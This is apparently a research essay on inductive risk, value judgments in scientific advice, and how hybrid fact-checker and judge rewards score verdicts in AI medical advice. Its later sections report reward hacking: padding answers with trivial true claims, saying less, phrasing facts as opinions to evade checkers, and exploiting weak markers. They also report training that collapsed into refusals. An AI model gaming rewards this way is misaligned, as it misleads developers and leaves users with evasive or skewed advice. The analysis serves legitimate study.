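The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to Rudner's third step by distinguishing between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it. Robert Audi later used this distinction to assess Rudner's argument. The consequences of a mistake clearly matter when deciding whether to swallow the tablet, but it is less clear that they matter when deciding whether to believe it is harmless. According to Douglas, Levi thought scientists should judge evidence by shared "canons of inference", such as simplicity and explanatory power, and ignore the wider consequences for society.

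A scientist of this kind still has to decide how cautious to be, but for the sake of finding the truth. Before physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012, they required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce it only about once in 3.5 million tries. A false discovery would have sent their colleagues to study a particle that didn't exist, which is a reason for caution, though not a moral one. Levi also thought scientists whose results fall short of their standard should suspend judgment rather than conclude there is no effect.

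Douglas reads the same practice differently, arguing that physicists can demand very strong evidence because hardly anyone suffers while they wait. It is often right to accept weaker evidence that a new drug works when the disease is deadly and has no treatment, and reasonable to demand more when the disease is mild and doctors can already treat it.

In *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend science's own standards. They point out that a significance test only helps to decide whether an effect in the data is real. To accept a broader claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, scientists need several kinds of evidence that rule out the alternatives. They also think that bringing in social values would make matters worse, because disagreements about values are harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence. But they accept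 that scientific advice to policymakers may be a harder case.

Dressel takes a position in between. An ideal scientist could give no weight to consequences outside science, so value judgments of this kind are avoidable. But in some cases the scientist ought to consider those consequences.

Levi's approach would let a checker use "supported" consistently, to mean that a claim meets the standards of its field, whatever anyone plans to do with it. An answer made of supported claims could still be dangerous to act on, and a true warning could fail the check because there was not yet enough evidence for it.

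### Hedging

Betz (2013, *In defence of the value free ideal*) agrees that evidence can't settle which risk of error to accept, but denies that scientists have to take such a risk. They can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by saying that something is possible, that they haven't been able to rule it out, or that it follows if one accepts a certain error rate. Betz points out that a full statement of what scientists don't know is itself well confirmed. He proposes that scientists' claims should be as certain as those policymakers already take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic and coal burns.

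Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests what kind of statement suits each. Betz wants advice in this form because citizens and their representatives should decide which risks to take, and can't do so if the findings already contain the experts' moral views.

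Douglas anticipated this defence too. Scientists who hedge still have to decide that the remaining uncertainty is too small to mention, and she considers that a moral judgment. Betz replies that doubts this small apply to everything, including the claim that the Earth isn't flat, and make no difference to any decision. The threshold formula mostly supports him. A claim that is 99.99% likely fails the threshold only if wrong acceptance is at least 9,999 times as bad as wrong rejection. Such cases are rare, though the atomic bomb was one.

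A hedge can also state the value judgment as a condition. Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, argues that scientists may engage with values as long as their knowledge doesn't depend on values from outside science. In another paper he applies this to earthquakes. If the chance of a major earthquake in the next few days is 5%, seismologists should tell residents that they should leave if being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving needlessly. They shouldn't sound the all-clear. After the 2009 earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila, a court convicted experts over the reassurance residents had received, although an appeal court later acquitted most of them.

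### An answer short enough to use

These replies work better for a scientist writing a report than for an adviser who has only one sentence to answer in. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, imagines someone who wants to cross the road, sees a truck coming and asks an expert whether there is time. To answer yes or no, the expert must judge when the truck will arrive and how much worse it is to be hit than to wait. If being hit is 10,000 times as bad, the expert should say yes only when more than 99.99% sure.

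Levi's distinction doesn't help the expert, who knows that the other person will step into the road on hearing "yes". Suspending judgment doesn't avoid the decision either, because the person will still either cross or wait, just as a patient will either take tonight's tablet or not.

Betz's hedges can be short, but a short one may be useless. "You might be hit," for example, is true of every crossing. To say something more useful, the expert has to decide which dangers are worth mentioning to this person. Betz acknowledges the worry that people will ignore overly careful advice. He notes that his opponents haven't offered detailed evidence of this, but thinks it needs investigating.

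Jeffrey's reply holds up best. "About 90% likely to be safe with your blood thinner" is barely longer than "safe", and it leaves the decision to the patient. But the patient has to be able to use a percentage, and an answer with thirty claims would be unreadable with a percentage after each.

Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise policymakers. Part of her case is about how they have to report their results. On the IPCC's scale, for example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "likely" means at least 66%. Suppose a scientist's best estimate is somewhere between 86% and 93%. "Very likely" may overstate the probability, and "likely" will probably make readers underestimate it. Which mistake is worse depends on what the readers will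 do. A finer scale would make both mistakes smaller, but a scale with only "safe" and "not safe" is as coarse as possible.

The level of confidence needed to give a short answer doesn't have to be the adviser's own choice. A patient who says "I'd give up almost anything to avoid a bleed" has partly set it, and a pharmacist can follow the profession's usual caution when the patient says nothing. But a checker that accepts "this tablet doesn't interact with your blood thinner" at 90% confidence has applied a threshold without consulting the patient or the pharmacist.

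### Which true facts to mention

Values also affect claims that nobody doubts, because an adviser has to choose among them. In the earlier example, a drug prevents 20 of the 30 strokes that 1,000 patients would otherwise have each year and causes 8 major bleeds. By those figures, all of the following are true:

- The drug prevents two thirds of strokes.
- It prevents more than twice as many strokes as it causes major bleeds.
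- In any one year, 980 of every 1,000 patients who take it are spared no stroke.
- It causes 8 major bleeds a year for every 1,000 patients.

A patient told only the first two facts will probably take the drug, while one told only the last two may well refuse it, yet a checker would give both answers full marks.

Rudner could set aside the choice of research problem because it comes before the research. An adviser can't set aside the choice of facts, because choosing them is part of giving the advice. The adviser can't mention everything either. A drug's leaflet may list dozens of side effects, and which ones matter depends on the patient. The risk of infertility, for example, matters more to a patient who wants children.

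A judge can mark down an irrelevant answer, such as the one that listed facts about immigration law when the question was about an immigration lawyer. A slanted answer is harder to catch because everything in it is relevant. The judge has to know about the bleeds to notice that they are missing. So the judge's part of the reward depends on factual knowledge, just as the checker's part depends on a view about costs.

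Sometimes the selection happens before anyone writes an answer. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt describes research on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. About 90% of government-funded experiments reported harmful effects, and none of the industry-funded ones did. A checker that retrieved only the industry's studies would find support for the claim that experiments have found no harm from low doses.

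People also choose which statements go into training data for truthfulness. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models, which learn to score text, on datasets of true and false statements, mostly about science and everyday facts. The models then scored pairs of political statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and tended to score the left-leaning statement higher. This tendency was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

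Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar lean, and it was greater in larger models, though all the models were small by current standards. The experiment doesn't show where the lean came from. It could reflect which truths the datasets contained, associations the models learned from their original training text, or a real connection between some factual claims and some political positions, which is plausible for climate. None of these explanations would show that the left-leaning opinions were true. Many political statements are about what a government should do, which no dataset of facts can settle. But a reward model scores any sentence, so one trained only on facts will score opinions as well.

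## Why a rating cannot be divided afterwards into belief and value

When a reward model is trained on people's ratings of advice, each rating combines what the rater believed with what the rater cared about. Some researchers would leave the advice whole and separate belief from value within the rating. A designer who knew that a high rating came from a mistaken belief could then correct the belief and keep the value judgment.

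*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates the idea with a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes gave the hand a good score when it was only in front of the ball. A designer who knows these viewers thought the hand was holding the ball can reward grasping, which is what they approved of.

Separating fact from value also affects who should do the rating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that people who supply evidence about facts typically need credentials, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge, while those who supply evidence about a community's views can qualify by being a representative sample of it. If advice gets a single score, the same raters have to meet both requirements.

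### Two raters who both give 4

Suppose someone recovering from an illness asks a chatbot whether to book a non-refundable trip for the spring, and the chatbot recommends booking it. A rater scores the advice by its expected value to that person:

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss.

Here p is the chance that the person will be well enough to travel, the gain is how good the trip would be, and the loss is how bad it would be to pay for it and stay at home. Rater A thinks p is 0.5, the gain is 10 and the loss is 2, so A's score is 5 − 1 = 4. Rater B is more hopeful about the recovery but less keen on travel. B thinks p is 0.75, the gain is 6 and the loss is 2, so B's score is 4.5 − 0.5, also 4.

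A checker then finds that the true chance is 0.25. If A and B had known this, A's score would have been 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and B's would have been 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The designer knows the score of 4 and the correct probability, but still doesn't know whether to deduct 3 points or 4.

Other raters who also put the loss at 2 and gave a score of 4 would need different corrections. Someone who knew the true chance must have put the gain at 22, so the designer should leave the score at 4. Someone who thought the chance was only 0.1 must have put the gain at 58, so the designer should raise the score to 13.

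More ratings help to some extent. If the trip came with a full refund, A would rate the advice 5 and B would rate it 4.5, so a second score would distinguish them. But no number of scores is enough to reveal every rater's beliefs and values.

### Every choice fits more than one belief

Suppose another answer recommends spending the money on meals out, which A values at 2 whether or not the person recovers. A third rater, C, thinks the chance of recovery is only 0.25. Compared with A, C values every outcome twice as highly if the person is well and two thirds as highly if the person is ill. These values are plausible, since illness can make a meal much less enjoyable.

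| | Rater A | Rater C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person is well | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of the trip if well, if ill | 10, −2 | 20, −1.33 |
| Value of the meals if well, if ill | 2, 2 | 4, 1.33 |
| Score for the trip | 4 | 4 |
| Score for the meals | 2 | 2 |
| Score for the trip after hearing that the chance is 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Score for the meals after hearing that the chance is 0.25 | 2 | 2 |

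A and C will give the same score to any other advice too. C's probability of recovery is half of A's, but C's values in that case are double, so the two differences cancel. They also cancel if the person stays ill, because C's probability is one and a half times A's and C's values are two thirds as large. But when both raters hear the true chance of recovery, A switches to the meals and C still prefers the trip. No number of earlier scores would have been enough to predict this.

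The same construction works for any number of states, meaning the ways things could turn out that matter to the decision. Multiply the probability of each state s by any positive constant c(s), then divide the results by their sum, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If every utility in state s is then multiplied by Z / c(s), each product of probability and utility stays the same, so every option keeps its expected value. For C, the constants are 1 for recovery and 3 for illness, so Z is 2 and the utilities are multiplied by 2 for recovery and 2/3 for illness.

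Economists call this the identification problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much when he recovers and they can spend it together, she must think his chance is 10%. A factor of 81 is extreme, but even a factor of 3 lowers the 90% to 75%.

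Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory that derives probabilities from choices, knew about this problem. He wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". The usual response is to assume that values are the same in every state. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used an example with two currencies and an uncertain exchange rate to show that the derived probabilities then depend on what one treats as constant.

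Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen, and someone's choices among bets imply even odds if a dollar has the same value to them at either exchange rate. If a yen has the same value to them at either rate instead, the same choices imply odds of two to one that the dollar will be worth 100 yen. Neither assumption is obviously right for someone who shops in both the United States and Japan.

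A financial adviser may also recommend a fund that could lose money in a recession, when the client is more likely to lose their job and each lost dollar hurts more. A rater who gives this recommendation a low score might expect a recession, or might think being short of money in one would be terrible.

This doesn't matter to a designer who only wants to predict scores, because all the explanations predict the same ones. Tsakas makes the same point about predicting the wife's insurance choices. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone needs to use the belief or the value separately, as they do to correct a rater's mistake.

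### Raters who reason badly

A, B and C may be wrong about the facts, but they calculate perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of perfect calculation. They describe a person as a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They then ask whether an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could work out what the person wants.

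Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner, which turns rewards into actions, could ignore the reward. This part of the proof is trivial. Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation, but surprisingly, that doesn't help here. Among the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way, and that the person wants to do exactly what they do. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it.

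Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, but this argument is informal because they have no formal definition of "sensible". They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well, and that these assumptions cannot be learned from observation alone. They present this as an instance of Hume's problem of getting from "is" to "ought". People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

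The result about A and C, from Schervish and colleagues, assumes a perfectly consistent person and leaves unknown only how much of each choice comes from belief and how much from value. The constants in that result are all positive, so C can like the trip more than A does but can't dislike it in a state where A likes it. Armstrong and Mindermann also leave the rater's competence unknown, so their rater could hate the trip and score it highly out of incompetence. Telling A and C the true chance of illness would reveal the difference between them, but no amount of information about the illness would reveal that the rater is incompetent.

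No designer would take that rater seriously, and the practical question is how weak an assumption can rule out such cases. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A rater's mistakes would then be the kind a sensible person makes in a hurry. They think this may avoid the problem, though it still assumes something about what good reasoning is.

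A milder version of the problem affects ordinary training data. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a method for reducing the influence of raters' systematic biases, and notes that those biases can be estimated from the data only up to a common offset. Suppose one rater gives long answers 3 extra points and another gives them 1. Their biases could be 3 and 1, or they could be 2 and 0 if length really is worth a point. The data fit both equally well, so the designer has to declare which features count as bias and which as quality. *BA-DPO* calls that choice normative and recommends involving the people it affects.

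### Information that restores the split

One remedy is to ask raters for their beliefs as well as their scores. Suppose A says that p is 0.5 and scores the advice 4, then says that p is 0.75 for an identical trip by somebody healthier and scores that advice 7. Only a gain of 10 and a loss of 2 fit both answers, so the designer can calculate A's score for any other probability. A second trip with the same p of 0.5 would not have helped to identify the gain and loss. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the designer knows what raters believe and those beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

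The correction requires an extra question for every fact that matters, and its result is sensitive to the answers. If A says 0.7 in the second case but really believes 0.75, the designer calculates a gain of 11.5 and a loss of 3.5. A's corrected score at a true chance of 0.25 is then 0.25 instead of 1. People's reports of probabilities may well be as noisy as their answers about their risk tolerance. Lang and Forré also concede that nobody has a full list of the features a rater considers. They suggest that language models might help to represent these features, but haven't tested this.

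Paying people for accurate answers brings back the original problem, since the money may be worth more to them in one state than in another. Tsakas avoids this by asking about something else. Suppose the husband may join a drug trial in which half the patients get the drug. Once the wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares whether he got the drug or a placebo, so she has no reason to distort her answer about that.

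She says that the chance he got the drug is 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. The overall chance is 50%, so she must think he has a 25% chance of recovery in the trial, because 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 20% of 25%, or 5%. Since half the patients get the placebo, her estimate for him without the drug is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The method needs only two answers from her, but somebody has to find a suitable trial, or something like it, for every belief, which is hard to imagine for training data with thousands of answers.

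A designer can instead tell raters the facts before they score. If A and B are both told that the chance is 0.25, they give 1 and 0, and nobody needs to know what they would otherwise have believed. Schervish and colleagues' own solution was similar. It used hypothetical choices in which a chance process with known odds determines the state. Raters could also score the advice twice, once supposing that the person will certainly be well and once that they certainly won't. A would give 10 and −2, and a program could combine those scores with the probability a checker later finds.

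This is probably the best option for advice that depends on one or two facts, but the number of scores grows quickly. Five yes-or-no facts have 32 possible combinations. The raters also have to set aside what they really think, and someone has to establish the facts, which includes deciding how much certainty is enough.

The designer can assume that values are constant across states without asking extra questions, but still needs a record of many choices. The designer would then conclude that the rater is A rather than C, because A values the meals equally in sickness and in health. If the rater is really C, the designer will mark down a trip that C would still recommend if C knew all the facts. Tsakas thinks the assumption is reasonable only for people who have no stake in which state occurs. It might be acceptable for a quiz about foreign capitals, but not for decisions about someone's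 health or savings.

Researchers who infer preferences from longer sequences of decisions use similar remedies. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work in economics and machine learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. By their count, a problem with ten states and two possible actions has 211 unknown quantities, while the person's behaviour supplies only 10 known ones. Many economists therefore assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A designer can't use that assumption to find raters' factual mistakes, because it rules them out.

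Other researchers treat the values as known. Some recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve by assuming that the players want to win the game. It would be much harder to say in advance what everyone wants from a trip or a medical treatment.

### Judges that mix kinds of value

When the rater is a language model, asking it separately for its beliefs is easy, but the answers may not be separate. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish between moral, grammatical and economic goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from terrible to admirable, then made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. Another 68 sentences kept the acts but added an irrelevant object, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist while the narrator donates a kidney.

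People judged morality and grammar separately, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05. Many of the models let moral content affect their grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, the small model Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water. Grammatical errors barely affected the models' moral ratings, which stayed close to people's.

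The results for price bear more directly on advice, because what a watch costs is a matter of fact. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated at about 0.6 with real prices and at 0.46 with people's judgments of how moral the act was. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the moral judgments and at most 0.3 with price. So a model's answer to a factual question can partly reflect moral approval.

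The grammar results are stronger evidence than the economic ones, because a model asked to rate the economic value of a sentence about a watch and a kidney donation might reasonably count more than the price of the watch. Cho and colleagues also compared the economic ratings with shop prices rather than people's guesses, so they can't say whether people would make the same mistake.

Researchers found evidence that moral information was causing errors in models' price and grammar ratings. They identified the direction in a model's internal activity that tracks morality and reversed the activity along it while the model answered. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and it also improved grammar ratings. But the effect varied by layer, and a designer needs access to the model's internals to make this change.

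The large closed models in the study didn't show the problem in their ratings, although some smaller versions did. A developer using a strong model as a judge may therefore have less to worry about, while one using a small judge to save money should test it first. Judgments of grammar and prices can be tested against people's ratings and shop prices. When a judge scores whether a treatment is "appropriate", no comparable standard shows how much of the score is disapproval of the patient.

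## What a hybrid reward does with a sentence that will not split

A training algorithm needs one number for every answer, whether or not anyone can split the advice in it. Most hybrid rewards produce that number by adding a checker's result to a judge's score:

reward = a × (share of checked claims supported) + (1 − a) × (judge's score).

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the facts count. A high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. With a at 0.5, an answer earns 0.8 if all its facts are correct and the judge scores it 0.6, or if 60% of its facts are correct and the judge gives it a perfect score.

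Published rewards vary this pattern. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) trains models to explain medical reports to patients, with a weight of 0.4 on factual claims, 0.3 on a checklist for the particular case, and 0.3 on setting out the reasoning in a fixed format. The Meta reward that Amatya and colleagues reproduced adds a judge's score to S / (1 + T), where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. The extra 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also favours longer answers. Two supported claims out of two earn 0.67, and nine out of nine earn 0.9.

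*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a Chinese medical model, treats a quality score plus a penalty for the share of false claims as the standard form, and describes two ways models exploit it. A model can pad its answer with true but unimportant statements, which lowers the share of false ones without correcting any. It can also say less, so there is less to get wrong. Xie and colleagues guard against both by counting only claims that are both relevant and supported, and by setting a target number of claims for each case.

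None of these formulas settles where "this treatment is appropriate for you" should count.

### Two ways to sort criteria

In the Open Rubric System, Jia and colleagues have a judge compare each answer with another randomly chosen answer to the same prompt. The judge lists the differences between the two, writes weighted criteria that fit those differences, and scores the answer on each criterion from −2 (much worse than the other) to 2 (much better). The reward is the weighted average of these scores, plus a constant times the net number of program tests the answer passes (passes minus failures).

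Suppose the judge scores an answer 2 on a criterion with weight 3 and −1 on a criterion with weight 1. The weighted average is (3 × 2 − 1) / 4, or 1.25. If the answer passes two program tests and fails one, and the constant is 0.5, the reward is 1.75.

Having the judge list the differences between two answers before scoring them suits advice. If one answer is "take the drug" and the other is "it depends how you feel about bleeding", the judge has to identify that contrast first. Without this step, the judge's agreement with human preferences fell from 90.7% to 88.9% on one benchmark. But a program test can catch a wrong bleeding rate only if somebody has written the right rate into it. Otherwise the judge has to catch the error.

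Robust Rubric Rewards, by Yu and colleagues, uses programs more widely. Each criterion has a weight, a label of "essential" or "additional" and, where possible, the name of a program that can test it. A language model reads the answer and extracts the relevant value, such as a time or a number, and the program compares it with a target. The language model is never shown the target, because it might copy it instead of reading the answer. A judge scores the other criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets a total reward of zero.

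Their rule is that a program should check an extracted value, never the extractor's own judgment, so "the answer correctly finds the drug appropriate" goes to the judge. But a designer can follow the rule and still turn the verdict into a program test. The extractor reports only whether the answer says "take" or "decline", which requires no judgment, and the program compares that word with a stored target of "decline". Whoever wrote the target made the value judgment before the model answered. That works if the writer knew what this patient cares about. If not, the program enforces the writer's own threshold, even though the test looks as neutral as checking a date.

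### Leave it out, check it or judge it

In an invented case, a patient asks about the drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 8 major bleeds a year per 1,000 people, and says a bleed would be three times as bad for them as a stroke. For this patient, the 8 bleeds are as bad as 24 strokes, so the drug isn't worth taking.

Answer X makes five factual claims and gets one wrong, the year regulators approved the drug. It concludes that the drug is worth taking if a bleed is less than 2.5 times as bad as a stroke. Answer Y gives the 20 and the 8 correctly and concludes, "This drug is appropriate for you." X is the better advice because its mistake doesn't affect the decision, while Y recommends the wrong thing. Suppose the judge scores both answers 0.7, and a is 0.5.

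Methods that extract claims for fact-checking commonly leave out verdicts. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for measuring factual accuracy that Amatya and colleagues use for their comparison, ignores advice and subjective opinions. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) exclude suggestions and normative opinions, and keep only the specific fact from a sentence that mixes a fact with general language. From "at 8 bleeds per 1,000, this drug is well worth taking", a checker would receive only the bleeding rate.

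X then has four supported claims out of five, and its reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.75. Y has two out of two and a reward of 0.85, so training pushes the model towards Y. X's reward is lower because of an irrelevant date, and Y's bad recommendation does not reduce its reward.

A target number of claims, like the one Xie and colleagues use, would give X the higher score here, but only because X is longer. If Y had contained three more correct facts, it would have scored higher again with the same bad recommendation.

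Some designs go further and discourage recommendations. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that includes the share of an answer's claims that a judge considers verifiable. If the judge doesn't count "appropriate for you" as verifiable, a model can raise its reward by giving no recommendation. Excluding opinions from checking also lets a model avoid the checker by wording a factual claim as an opinion. *Nomad* (2026) tells its claim extractor to skip opinions and vague assertions, and "the bleeding risk seems modest to me" is both.

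**Sending verdicts to the checker** also has some support. *AFaCTA* (2024), a method for labelling factual claims, counts a partly subjective statement as factual if it explicitly presents verifiable facts. Its example is "MIT is one of the best universities in the world", which may express a feeling about MIT but may also assert something that rankings and surveys can confirm. Similarly, "this treatment is appropriate" could mean that guidelines recommend it.

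If the checker uses this patient's ratio of 3, it marks Y's verdict as false, so Y has two supported claims out of three. X's conditional verdict is true, so X has five out of six. X correctly earns more than Y, 0.77 to 0.68, but only because the checker's threshold happens to match the patient's. A checker that treated bleeds and strokes as equally bad would pass Y's verdict, and Y would earn 0.85.

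Xie and colleagues' system works much like this. It treats recommendations as claims and checks them against about 54,000 entries and passages from drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. A claim passes if the evidence supports it or doesn't contradict it. If there is no explicit evidence, it passes if it reflects medical consensus. In their formula, the test of support uses only the claim and the retrieved evidence, while a separate test of relevance uses the patient's question and earlier conversation. If a patient said that bleeds frighten them more than strokes, the remark would therefore help to show whether a recommendation is relevant, but not whether it is right.

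Their training improved the answers, raising the overall score from 1.63 to 1.83. Removing the claim check or the checklist lowered it to 1.72 or 1.75. Three clinicians compared answers to 250 new cases without knowing which model wrote them, and they preferred this model to one trained on a single judge's score. These results are good evidence for using both kinds of reward, but Xie and colleagues didn't test how the model treats patients whose priorities differ from the guidelines'.

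Often the evidence neither supports nor refutes a verdict, and the designer has to choose a default. Baichuan-M3's checker can label a claim "uncertain", but the claim gets the same penalty as a false one. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), software for scoring answers against rubrics, lets a judge answer "cannot assess" and offers four ways of handling that answer, including skipping the criterion, counting it as zero and giving partial credit. Suppose a checker passes X's conditional verdict but can't assess Y's bare one. If the designer skips Y's verdict, Y wins. If it counts as zero, X wins, and if it earns half credit, they tie at 0.77.

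A reward can also give a model points for declining to answer. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model with a probability p of being right expects 2p − (1 − p) points for answering, which is more than 1 only if p is above two thirds. KnowRL is for short factual questions. If the same scoring were applied to verdicts, it would teach a model to give one only when it was more than two thirds sure that the checker would agree, whatever the patient thought. It could also make the model too cautious, since every run with the released learning rate collapsed into refusals.

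Most routing rules imply **sending verdicts to the judge**. The checker's results for X and Y are then the same as when the designer leaves verdicts out, so X wins only if the judge marks Y down enough. In general, the judge's preference for the better answer has to exceed the other answer's lead on facts multiplied by a / (1 − a). At a = 0.5 that is 0.2, so if the judge gives X 0.7, it has to give Y less than 0.5. At a = 0.8 it is 0.8, so X loses even if the judge gives Y zero.

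| What happens to the verdict | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
|---|---|---|
| The designer leaves it out | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The checker uses the patient's ratio of 3 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| The checker uses a ratio of 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| The checker can't assess Y's verdict and gives half credit | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The judge lowers Y's score to 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A good judge might well give Y 0.4 or less, but to do so it has to remember the patient's remark about bleeds, multiply 8 by 3, compare the result with 20, and know that 8 is the right figure. If Y had claimed 4 bleeds, Y's verdict would fit its own numbers, since 4 × 3 is only 12, and a judge that trusted the answer would approve. The checker would mark the 4 as false, but this would lower Y's reward no more than a wrong approval date would, even though the 4 led to the bad advice.

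### Why adding the parts falls short

Better weights can't solve this problem. Suppose a patient thinks a bleed is exactly as bad as a stroke, and a drug prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 patients. If it causes 8 bleeds, the right verdict is "take it". If it causes 30, the right verdict is "decline". Suppose also that every answer states the number of bleeds correctly, and that the reward adds a score for the facts to a fixed score for each verdict. Within each case, both verdicts get the same fact score, so only the verdict scores determine which answer gets the higher reward. "Take it" needs the higher score in the first case and "decline" needs it in the second, which is impossible because the verdict scores are the same in both cases.

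| | "Take it" | "Decline" |
|---|---|---|
| The drug causes 8 bleeds | p + t (right) | p + d (wrong) |
| The drug causes 30 bleeds | q + t (wrong) | q + d (right) |

When there are 8 bleeds, the right answer scores higher only if p + t is greater than p + d, so t must be greater than d. When there are 30 bleeds, the right answer scores higher only if q + d is greater than q + t, so d must be greater than t. These can't both be true, so no sum of a score for facts and a score for verdicts ranks the right answer above the wrong one in both cases.

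Changing the weights only changes the sizes of p, q, t and d. Adding criteria doesn't help if each one concerns only the facts or only the verdict. If the fact scores are positive, multiplying the two scores fails for the same reason, because p × t is greater than p × d only if t is greater than d.

Some designs already use something other than a simple sum, but they don't solve this problem. Yu and colleagues give zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion, which penalizes false figures severely, but all four answers here have correct figures. *Baichuan-M3* scales the penalty for false claims by the quality score, so the penalty is close to zero when that score is below 0.75 and close to full strength when it is above 0.95. An answer with no false claims earns its quality score. With the scores of 0.7 in the earlier example, X and Y would get almost the same reward, because the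 penalty for X's wrong date would be close to zero.

The proof assumes that "take it" earns the same score in both rows. A judge that takes into account how many bleeds the drug causes can score "take it" high in one row and low in the other, and then the sum works. But that judge also has to get the number of bleeds right, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta didn't trust a judge to do. A bare verdict therefore fails the second condition for a clean split, that a judge can settle the value part without the facts.

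If the judge doesn't know the facts, the best it can do is favour whichever verdict is right more often. Suppose the drug suits 70% of the patients in the training data. A judge that prefers "take it" will be right 70% of the time, and the model will learn to recommend the drug to everyone. The checker won't correct this, because the model can state every figure accurately and still give the other 30% the wrong advice.

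*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related fault in ordinary rubrics. A weighted sum counts each criterion independently, although some criteria matter only if others hold. An answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical caveat if it gives no medical advice. The paper's alternative reduces a criterion's credit when the criterion it depends on looks doubtful.

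Lv and colleagues trained the same small model with different ways of combining the scores. On 500 cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, the model scored 56.7 with a plain weighted sum and 62.9 with their method. A strict version, in which a criterion counts for nothing if the one it depends on fails, scored 54.6. So the links between criteria matter, but the scores for single criteria are too unreliable for all-or-nothing rules. The dependencies they describe concern things like evidence and caveats, so the experiment supports the general argument but doesn't directly test verdicts.

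A study of legal work supports the same conclusion. According to the survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues, rubric scores in that study had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true ranking of the answers' quality, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons between answers. The survey suggests that the rubric's dimensions may not match what experts look for. Interactions between criteria could be another reason, but the figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

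### How models exploit the scoring

The proof holds even if scoring is perfect. In practice, judges and checkers make mistakes, and a model in training learns to give answers that exploit them. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026).

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. During training, a single language model marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Afterwards, a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the two sets of marks came from the markers.

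Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training once with a weak marker, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak marker agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. The weak marker wrongly gave credit for about 10% of criteria.

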